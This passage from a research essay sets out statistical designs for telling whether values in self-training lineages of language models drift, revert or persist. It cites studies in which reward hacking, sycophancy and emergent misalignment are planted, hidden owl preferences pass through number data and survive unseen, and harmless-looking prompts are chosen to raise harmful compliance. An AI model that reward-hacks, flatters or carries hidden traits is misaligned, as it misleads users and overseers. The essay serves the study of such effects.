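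This advice works for short-record bias, but scoring noise produces a short half-life, and more data make the estimate look more certain. For that problem, Grabowski and colleagues recommend including the known error variance in the model, which reduced false findings in their simulations. Both sides agree that an estimated pull means little unless the analysis accounts for error. An experimenter who saves every checkpoint can score earlier models again, whereas few biologists can remeasure a species' ancestors.

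### Ten generations of a preference for owls

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a planted trait for ten generations. It relied on *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that praised owls. This "teacher" then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the filtered continuations from the previous one.

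The researchers ran three lineages and scored every model on 20 prompts that asked it to choose an animal, with three answers to each. The score was the share of these 60 answers that mentioned an owl. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

They also used a *probe*, which measures a trait from the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each lineage, they found the direction in which the other two lineages' teachers had moved away from the original model, and the probe measures how far a model has moved in that direction.

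| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe, as a share of the teacher's value | 1 | about 0.75 | 0.575 |

Both measures fell most at the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. That step is a different process from the others, so any fit should exclude it.

Incomplete learning under restarts would shrink the trait by a constant proportion each generation and eventually remove it. Vo and colleagues fitted both this curve and one that levels off at a floor to the pooled scores. The floor curve has the form of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck mean with a resting point of 23% and a persistence of 0.73. A third possibility is a *power law*, in which the trait shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of generations doubles. The last row below shows a power law drawn through the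 scores at generations 1 and 10.

| Curve | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportion, 0.57 × 0.91ᵗ | 52% | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| Floor, 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73ᵗ | 55% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Power law, 0.556 × t^(−0.42) | 56% | 21% | 16% | 8% |

The floor curve scored better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters (−68.0 against −64.2; lower is better). With only ten points, however, the usual small-sample correction changes the scores to −60.0 and −60.2, which is effectively a tie. The points also depend on one another, because each generation trains on the last one's output. Vo and colleagues present the floor only as a hypothesis and state that ten generations are too few to distinguish it from slow decay to zero.

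Single lineages provide even less information. In one, the estimated persistence for decay to zero had an interval from 0.857 to 0.977, which corresponds to a half-life of 4.5 to 30 generations. The researchers also picked two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so the decay rates may not be typical. The amount of data mattered a great deal. When they cut one lineage's first training set to 444 examples, owl mentions on an earlier set of prompts fell from 36.7% to 3.9%.

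The probe is much less noisy, and its decline clearly slowed. The average share it kept each generation rose from 0.955 over generations 1 to 5 to 0.985 over generations 5 to 10, so a constant rate of proportional decline does not fit. A power law with an exponent of 0.11 fits closely. When fitted to the first seven generations, it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the power law held, the probe would still be at 0.45 after 100 generations.

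That forecast is accurate, but the values moved by only 0.012 over those three generations. A curve with a floor of 0.56 and a persistence of about 0.76 also passes within about 0.003 of the reported values. At generation 20 the two curves would be only 0.03 apart, at 0.53 and 0.56. Reducing noise therefore doesn't settle the question if the chain is too short.

### No expression, but a change inside

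A *system prompt* is text placed before the user's message that tells a model what role to play. Vo and colleagues trained and tested their models with Qwen's default system prompt, then tested them again with an empty one. With the empty prompt, the tenth-generation models no longer mentioned owls in any of their 180 answers. The teachers still did in 75% to 87% of theirs, so the keyword count could detect the trait under that prompt. The probe was still positive for the tenth-generation models on every prompt in every lineage, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' values.

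A positive probe value does not prove that the trait is present. The probe was also positive under the default prompt in a fourth lineage, whose teacher produced almost no usable data, although the trait had not passed on. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test, adding the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original model to the original's internal activity while it wrote. With the empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, pooled over the three lineages. The same procedure with the fourth lineage, or with a lineage that never had the trait, produced no mentions of owls.

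The tenth-generation models could therefore still produce the behaviour, even though they never showed it with the empty prompt. An experimenter who used only that prompt would have concluded that the lineage had returned completely to its starting value. No one has tested whether a model that scores zero would still pass the trait to its successors. If it would, the score leaves out part of what determines the next generation, and a statistical model fitted only to scores could fail however many answers the experimenter samples.

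### Judges and probes that change

Scoring errors can persist across generations. If an experimenter replaces the judge halfway through a lineage and the new judge scores 5 points higher, every later score includes that difference, which looks like a lasting change in the model. If the judge varies from one generation to the next, its errors are temporary and look like mean reversion. Using the latest model in the lineage as the judge is worse, because its standards can move along with the values it measures and leave the score unchanged.

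Kiley and Vaisey found a version of this in their survey. The question with the strongest sign of lasting change asked about confidence in the executive branch of government. Its wording stayed the same, but in one panel the president changed between the first two waves, so the later answers were about a different administration. In that panel w was 0.95, compared with 0.57 in a later panel with the same president throughout.

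Small changes of this kind are easy to make. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, and the researchers dropped ten questions from the benchmark. If a model had fulfilled half of all requests, including those ten, removing them would lower its score from 50% to 48.8%. Changing the scoring method can have a larger effect. When Vo and colleagues compared their keyword count with a language-model judge, the two agreed on 98% of answers at some checkpoints but 83% at others.

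The simplest protection is to save every answer and have one fixed judge score all generations together at the end. If the judge has to change during a run, both judges should score the same answers from several generations, since a correction estimated from one generation may not hold for another.

Vo and colleagues kept each probe's direction fixed, so changes in its score came from the models. But with a fixed probe, we can't tell whether a trait has faded or the network has begun to represent it in a different direction. Refitting the probe in every generation would track the trait as its direction changes, but the scores would no longer be on a common scale.

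### Random walks that look orderly

Researchers often record thousands of internal values at each checkpoint and summarise them with *principal component analysis*, instead of choosing a direction in advance. This method finds the direction in which the checkpoints vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components often shows a smooth path, which can be mistaken for evidence of a trend or an attractor.

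Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a pure random walk also produces such paths. In a long walk through very many dimensions, the kth principal component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61% for the first and 15% for the second, although the walk has no preferred direction. With only eleven checkpoints, the shares are 62% and 16%.

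The position along component k follows a cosine curve with k half-waves. Along the first component, the walk moves smoothly from one level to another and slows down at the end, which looks like a value approaching a resting point. Along the second, it moves away and comes back, which looks like a value recovering from a disturbance. Neither pattern is evidence of a pull, because the method computes these directions from the whole path and selects those that make the path look smoothest and largest. Before interpreting such a plot, researchers should run the same analysis on simulated random walks with the same number of checkpoints.

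The opposite mistake is to miss a real pull. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in very many dimensions almost never comes near its resting point. Each coordinate keeps returning to its resting value, but at any moment thousands of others are away from theirs, so the total distance from the resting point settles at a nearly constant value. With φ = 0.9 in every direction, that distance is about 2.3 times the length of a typical step. A lineage that starts at its resting point will move away, level off at that distance and stay there, so its failure to return to M₀ is no evidence against a pull.

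If the pull is stronger in some directions than in others, the directions with the weakest pull eventually dominate the leading components. A plot of a long lineage could then look like a random walk even if the pull is strong in other directions.

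## Experiments that could tell the models apart

Ten scores from one lineage are rarely enough to identify the process that produced them. But a developer who controls the loop can run it many times from the same model, deliberately shift the value, copy a lineage halfway through, or change one component while keeping the rest fixed.

The number of lineages these designs need depends on the strength of the pull. The calculations compare a persistence of 0.9 with a random walk, and assume exact scores, independent lineages and normally distributed noise of constant size. The test is one-sided at the 5% level, and the target is 80% *power* (an 80% chance of detecting the pull if it exists).

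### Many lineages from one model

The simplest experiment is to run the same loop on many copies of M₀, each with a different random seed, and compute the mean and variance of the value score across lineages in each generation. Evolutionary biologists do the same with replicate populations founded by a single clone. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* attributes change mainly to chance if the variance grows and the mean doesn't change, and mainly to selection if the mean shifts without the variance growing.

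Experimenters can test for a pull toward the mean by measuring how fast the variance between lineages grows. After ten generations, the variance is 10σ² under a random walk and 4.6σ² under mean reversion with a persistence of 0.9, a ratio of 0.46. The number of lineages needed to detect this difference depends on how the experimenter finds the noise size σ.

| | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
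| Variance, random walk | 10σ² | 20σ² |
| Variance, φ = 0.9 | 4.6σ² | 5.2σ² |
| Ratio | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Lineages needed if σ is known | 25 | 10 |
| Lineages needed if σ comes from the spread after generation 1 | about 40 | about 15 |
| Lineages needed in each of two loops, to compare their variances | 44 | 16 |

Longer lineages are the better buy. Forty lineages of ten generations take 400 rounds of training, while fifteen lineages of twenty take 300.

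Scoring noise can make this comparison misleading. With a σ of 0.03 and only 60 answers per score, most of the spread after generation 1 is scoring noise, so multiplying it by ten greatly overstates the spread a random walk should produce by generation 10. A pure random walk would then give a ratio of about 0.32, which is lower than the true ratio under real mean reversion. The experimenter can estimate the scoring variance by repeated scoring and has to subtract it from both figures.

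Another mistake is to count test questions instead of lineages. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which of a model's own answers to train on, an automatic verifier and the model's own judgement. With the first training seed, the model trained on the verifier's choices gave acceptable answers in 102 of 160 test cases, against 69 for the model trained on its own choices (p ≈ 0.000002). Across eight new seeds, the verifier-trained model did clearly better in two, clearly worse in one and about the same in five. The 160 cases gave a precise comparison of one pair of trained models, but little evidence of how another pair would compare.

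*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied how a judge's scores pass traits to a model, similarly found that differences between seeds made up 96% to 98% of the variance in its measure of transfer for a given pair of traits. In that setting, an experiment with one lineage per condition could barely separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the seed.

If real lineages are too expensive, simulated ones can show what to expect. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed three lineages of models that copy themselves, and compared one of them with 30 simulated lineages in which a simple program made the mutations. The selected skill improved at about the same rate in the real lineage as in the simulated ones. Unselected traits changed in all three real lineages, and the study tracked one of these traits, the content of a story, by its distance from the original.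 Such a distance grows under any of the candidate processes, and three lineages are too few to measure a variance.

### Displacement and release

A more efficient design creates the difference between lineages on purpose. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy of M₀ until its score is higher by d, and another until its score is lower by d. Several lineages then start from each copy, and the loop runs without further intervention. After t generations, the expected gap between the two groups is 2d × φᵗ. A trend shared by both groups does not change the expected gap, so it shrinks only if there is mean reversion.

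Suppose d is five noise steps, which makes the gap 10σ. After ten generations, the expected gap is still 10σ under a random walk, but 3.5σ under a persistence of 0.9. If σ is known and the loop has no trend, five lineages displaced in one direction are enough to tell the two models apart. Displacing lineages in both directions removes the need to assume no trend, and three in each direction give a power of about 90%. A t-test that estimates the spread from the same six lineages does about as well. If each score is based on 60 answers, the design needs four lineages in each direction to reach 80% power.

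Running the experiment for twenty generations barely reduces these numbers, because a random walk accumulates more noise while the gap closes. A larger displacement reduces them much more. If d is two noise steps, the experiment needs 15 lineages in each direction.

Weak mean reversion remains hard to detect. With a persistence of 0.99, only a tenth of the gap closes in ten generations, and detecting that takes about 130 lineages in each direction. Comparing variances instead would take nearly 1,600.

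Several things can close the gap without a pull:

- The experimenter picks lineages that happened to score high or low. Part of their displacement is scoring error, which disappears at the next measurement. Planting the displacement avoids this, as does scoring the chosen models again before release.
- The score approaches the end of its scale. Suppose selection adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a refusal in each generation, and the groups start at 0.55 and 0.85. Ten generations later they are at 0.90 and 0.98, so the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.08. In log-odds it hasn't changed.
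- The planted change is shallow. A short fine-tuning run may produce a tendency that any further training weakens, even if tendencies that arose within the loop would last.

The design also depends on where the two groups start. If there are two resting points, the groups converge when they start on the same side of the barrier and move apart when they start on opposite sides. A third, undisturbed group in the middle helps reveal this.

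Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran a displacement experiment without any training. Chains of language models repeatedly rephrased, continued or took inspiration from a text, passing each result to the next model. The researchers chose 20 human-written texts that covered a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and ran each chain for 50 steps with five seeds. They then fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

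final = I + s × initial

If the slope s is near 0, the starting text no longer matters. The resting point is I/(1 − s), the value that the line with slope s and intercept I maps to itself. The pull toward this point was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it was also stronger when the instructions left more freedom.

In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the slope after 50 steps is φ⁵⁰, which is 0.005 for a persistence of 0.9 and even smaller for 0.8. The final texts can therefore show that a chain no longer depends on its starting point, but not how quickly that dependence faded. After five steps, the slopes would be 0.59 and 0.33, which are easy to tell apart. For the same reason, an experiment on lineages should measure the gap in every generation.

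Sometimes populations already differ, so the experimenter does not need to displace them. *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* followed fly populations whose different origins had left them with very different early fertility. After 14 generations in the same laboratory, selection had made their early fertility converge.

The closest test on a model's values lasted only one round. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made 108 altered models by planting one of four faults in open models of 7 to 70 billion weights, then trained each altered model on its own outputs. In the simplest version, each model wrote its most probable answer to every prompt, with no filtering. The table shows 20 runs for each of three faults. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour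 that follows training on narrow harmful advice.

| Planted fault | Average change after one unfiltered round |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 points |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 points |

The fall in reward hacking could be the start of a return towards the original model or part of a common trend. Africa and Mani's results can't distinguish the two, because they displaced each fault in one direction only. They also left out runs in which the planting had failed, so the runs they kept will include some whose first scores were high by luck, and those scores tend to fall on remeasurement. A common trend is plausible because self-training also increased harmful compliance, which nobody had planted. Across their methods, the average score for harmful compliance on a separate benchmark rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

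### Splitting a lineage midway

The random walk and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process both assume that future scores depend on the past only through the current score. To test this, the experimenter can copy a model at generation 5, continue each copy with new random numbers, and compare the copies at generation 10.

Under a random walk, the branches scatter around the score their parent had at the split. Under mean reversion with a persistence of 0.9, they move on average 41% of the way from that score to the resting point. If the lineage has a trend of its own, perhaps because of an early accident in its data, the branches continue in the direction the parent was already moving.

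A more demanding version compares two models that both score 0.60, one that was displaced to 0.75 and returned, and one that stayed at 0.60 throughout. If their branches behave differently, the score omits something that affects later generations. Vo and colleagues propose a related test in which an owl lineage is continued after the trait has vanished from the answers.

The current model's weights may not capture everything from earlier rounds that affects later ones. A loop can also pass on stored training data, an updated judge or the internal state of the training algorithm. To test whether these matter, an experimenter can run two sets of branches from the same model, one that inherits all of these along with the weights and one that inherits only the weights. Any systematic difference between the two sets comes from what the second set lacks.

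Splitting also provides displaced models without the experimenter having to plant a displacement. Among 20 undisturbed lineages at generation 5, the highest and lowest should each be about 4.2 noise steps from the mean under a random walk, and 3.5 with a persistence of 0.9. Branches from these two models show whether displacements that arose inside the loop shrink. The experimenter has to score both models again before measuring the gap, for the same reason as before.

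### Changing one part at a time

*The number of answers.* If the movement comes from sampling, training on four times as many answers should halve the size of the noise and leave any trend unchanged. About 15 lineages in each loop are enough to detect the difference in variance. But the amount of data also affects how much a model learns in each round. When Guo and colleagues reduced the text per generation from 50,000 passages to 5,000, their measure of language structure peaked after one or two generations instead of three. Holding the number of training steps constant reduces this problem, but the model then sees each answer in the smaller set more often. Running a displaced pair of groups at each data size would show whether persistence changes along with the noise.

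*Fresh data and restarts.* Adding 10% original data should lower the persistence from 1 to 0.9 if those data are relevant to the value. The source of the data also matters. Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of the self-generated answers used to train their reward-hacking models. Answers from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size reduced the fault more than self-generated answers alone did, while answers from a much larger model reduced it less.

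Some training loops penalise departure from a reference model. Testing the effect of restarts in these loops requires four versions, because the weights can restart or continue and the reference can stay fixed or move. Roe and colleagues changed the weights and the reference together, so they ran only two of the four.

To isolate the effect of selection, an experimenter can replace the judge with a random choice that keeps the same number of answers. Guo and colleagues did this in an experiment with three conditions and five seeds per condition. The first condition kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions, the second kept a random 70%, and the third kept every passage. The structure score started at 0.41.

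| Filter | Score at generation 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.48 |

The random filter was statistically indistinguishable from no filter, so the judge's choices, and not the smaller dataset, kept the score up.

Another check would be to run the loop with a reversed judge, which keeps the answers that the real judge rates lowest. If selection by the two judges has equal and opposite effects, half the difference between the changes in the two runs is due to selection, and the average of the changes is due to everything else in the loop.

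Africa and Mani found signs that selection affects some values and not others. Sycophancy fell slightly without a filter but rose by 4.2 points when the model kept the candidate answer it was most confident in. It rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts, though that method rewrites answers rather than selecting among them. Of the five methods for producing training answers, only the one that checks agreement between answer formats differed significantly from unfiltered training. The starting model also mattered, with an average rise of 19.8 points in base models and about zero in instruction-tuned ones.

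For reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among as many as 16, apparently because the selection scores hardly predicted it. In most cases, the rate of reward hacking differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring candidates. An experimenter can measure how the rate varies with the scores before training, and if it barely changes, selection should have little effect.

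### Controls

At least one group of lineages should start from a model with nothing planted in it. Vo and colleagues ran such a lineage for two generations, with the same number sequences, filter and training. Their probe's reading for the owl trait stayed essentially at zero, so the procedure itself wasn't producing the signal. In a longer experiment, this group could also be used to measure any trend common to all the lineages.

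Every request for text needs its own random seed, because Liu and Han found that sharing and repeating seeds makes noise push in a consistent direction. All lineages should also run on the same hardware. Moving one such loop to another computing cluster changed its diversity score by up to 0.07, about four times the largest difference between repeats on the same cluster. If the upward lineages ran on one cluster and the downward ones on another, the effect of the hardware would look like part of the gap between them.

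Each lineage should train on the same amount of data. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Because the next generation trained on everything that passed, teachers with identical scores produced training sets of very different sizes.

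The training prompts should also stay the same throughout a lineage, even if they all look harmless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that self-distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not make their models less safe. They then selected harmless prompts whose training updates would favour unsafe answers. Training on the student's own answers to those prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 26% to 70% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 53% in Qwen3. Changing the prompts halfway through a lineage could therefore introduce a trend.

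Each round of scoring should use the same test questions and the same judge, but fresh answers from the model. Soubki and colleagues did this for sycophancy, sampling new responses to the same questions every five updates.

The experiment needs a minimum level of coherence, since a score means little once a model writes nonsense. But dropping incoherent lineages can create a false appearance of mean reversion. In Roe and colleagues' supervised runs, it would remove many of the models whose traits had grown, and so shrink the spread. A rule that stops lineages early has the same effect. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, repeatedly improved a model's answers to 189 tasks, and stopped work on a task when its quality barely changed for three cycles or when an index of drift passed a threshold. That rule is sensible for a safety monitor, but in a lineage experiment it would cut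 off the largest movements and make the rest look bounded.

### What each process predicts

| Process | Spread of lineages from one model | Gap after displacement | Branches of a displaced lineage | Change that helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | grows as √t | stays | scatter around their parent's score | more answers per generation slow the spread |
| Trend from selection | grows as √t while the mean moves | stays | keep moving in the common direction | a random judge stops the movement |
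| Pull to a fixed level | levels off | shrinks by a factor of φ per generation | return towards the resting point | removing the source of the pull lets the gap persist |
| Pull to a moving level | slows, then keeps growing | shrinks | follow the moving level | holding the source of the pull constant stops the growth |
| Selection that runs out of variation | can level off | stays, away from the ends of the scale | stay near their parent's score | varied answers restart the movement |
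| Two resting points | levels off, then grows as lineages cross | shrinks on one side of the barrier, widens across it | settle at either level if they start near the barrier | more noise makes crossings more frequent |

No single column distinguishes all six models. A spread that levels off is consistent with a pull toward one resting point, with variation running out and, for a while, with two resting points. A shrinking gap is consistent with either a fixed or a moving resting point. An experiment therefore needs at least the undisturbed and displaced lineages.

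### A protocol for a small open model

The experiment could use an open, instruction-tuned model with about 4 billion weights, which a single graphics processor can train. The value score could be the model's refusal rate on borderline requests, with the requests chosen so that the rate starts near 0.60 and can rise or fall. The loop should continually update the model on its own unfiltered answers, with no reference model and no fresh data, so that any pull toward a mean comes from the learner itself and not from a restart or a penalty.

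1. Run five pilot lineages for three generations and score every model twice, to estimate the noise size σ and the scoring noise. If σ is about 0.03, scoring 1,000 answers per model keeps the scoring noise at about half of that.
2. Plant displacements of five noise steps, here 0.15, so that one model starts near 0.75 and another near 0.45. Score both again before release.
3. Run 16 undisturbed lineages, six from the higher model and six from the lower one, for 20 generations each. This takes 560 rounds of training.
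4. Save every answer, and have one judge score all of them at the end in random order.
5. Count a lineage as lost when more than 5% of its answers are incoherent. If more than two of the 28 are lost, compare the groups at the last generation before the third loss, and recalculate the thresholds for that generation.
6. At generation 10, score the undisturbed lineages again. Choose the highest and lowest, score those two once more to measure their gap, and run four branches from each for ten generations.

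The decision rule uses two numbers from generation 20. G is the share of the original gap that remains. R is the variance of the undisturbed lineages, after subtracting scoring noise, divided by 20σ², where σ is estimated from all the one-generation changes. Under a random walk, both average 1, and G has a standard error of 0.26.

| G | R | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.58 | below 0.48 | pull towards a fixed level |
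| below 0.58 | 0.48 or more | a weak pull, or one whose resting point moves |
| 0.58 to 0.78 | any | undecided, so run more lineages |
| 0.78 to 1.42 | 0.48 or more | no pull with a half-life under about 13 generations |
| 0.78 to 1.42 | below 0.48 | levelling off without a pull, so add varied answers and see whether movement resumes |
| above 1.42 | any | the groups moved apart, so look for two resting points |

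G falls below 0.58 in 5% of experiments on a random walk and in about 90% of those with a persistence of 0.95. It rises above 0.78 in about 80% of experiments on a random walk and in fewer than 1% of those with a persistence of 0.95. R falls below its limit in 5% of experiments on a random walk and in 98% of those with a persistence of 0.9. If there is no pull, a shift of more than 0.066 in either direction in the mean of the undisturbed lineages indicates a trend rather than a random walk. The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a trend of about 0.005 per generation.

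Before the main runs begin, the experimenter should write down these limits, the main value score and how to handle lost lineages. If the pilot gives a different σ, the experimenter has to recalculate the limits for G from the ratio of the displacement to σ. A smaller σ makes the test more powerful, because the displacement of 0.15 is then more than five noise steps.

Each follow-up experiment can repeat the two displaced groups with one change, such as a restart, 10% fresh data, a real judge or a random one. Testing each change for ten generations takes 120 rounds.

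Published studies have run several parts of these experiments. Roe and colleagues ran many lineages from one seed model, but they counted how often a trait grew and did not estimate how fast the variance grew. Guo and colleagues started lineages from two levels and compared a real filter with a random one, but they used restart updates and measured language structure instead of values. Africa and Mani shifted values in one direction and then let them move for one round without selection. Vo and colleagues ran the unplanted control, and Liu and Han tested the sampling seeds.

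Sahoo and colleagues set their drift thresholds in a calibration phase before the main experiment and used a power calculation to choose 63 tasks per benchmark. Their units were tasks rather than lineages. They report the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

None of these studies split a lineage midway, and none displaced a value in both directions under continual updates without selection. Displacing a value both ways under those conditions is the most direct test for a pull that comes from the model itself. A first version with three lineages in each direction, each run for ten generations, would take 60 rounds of training.
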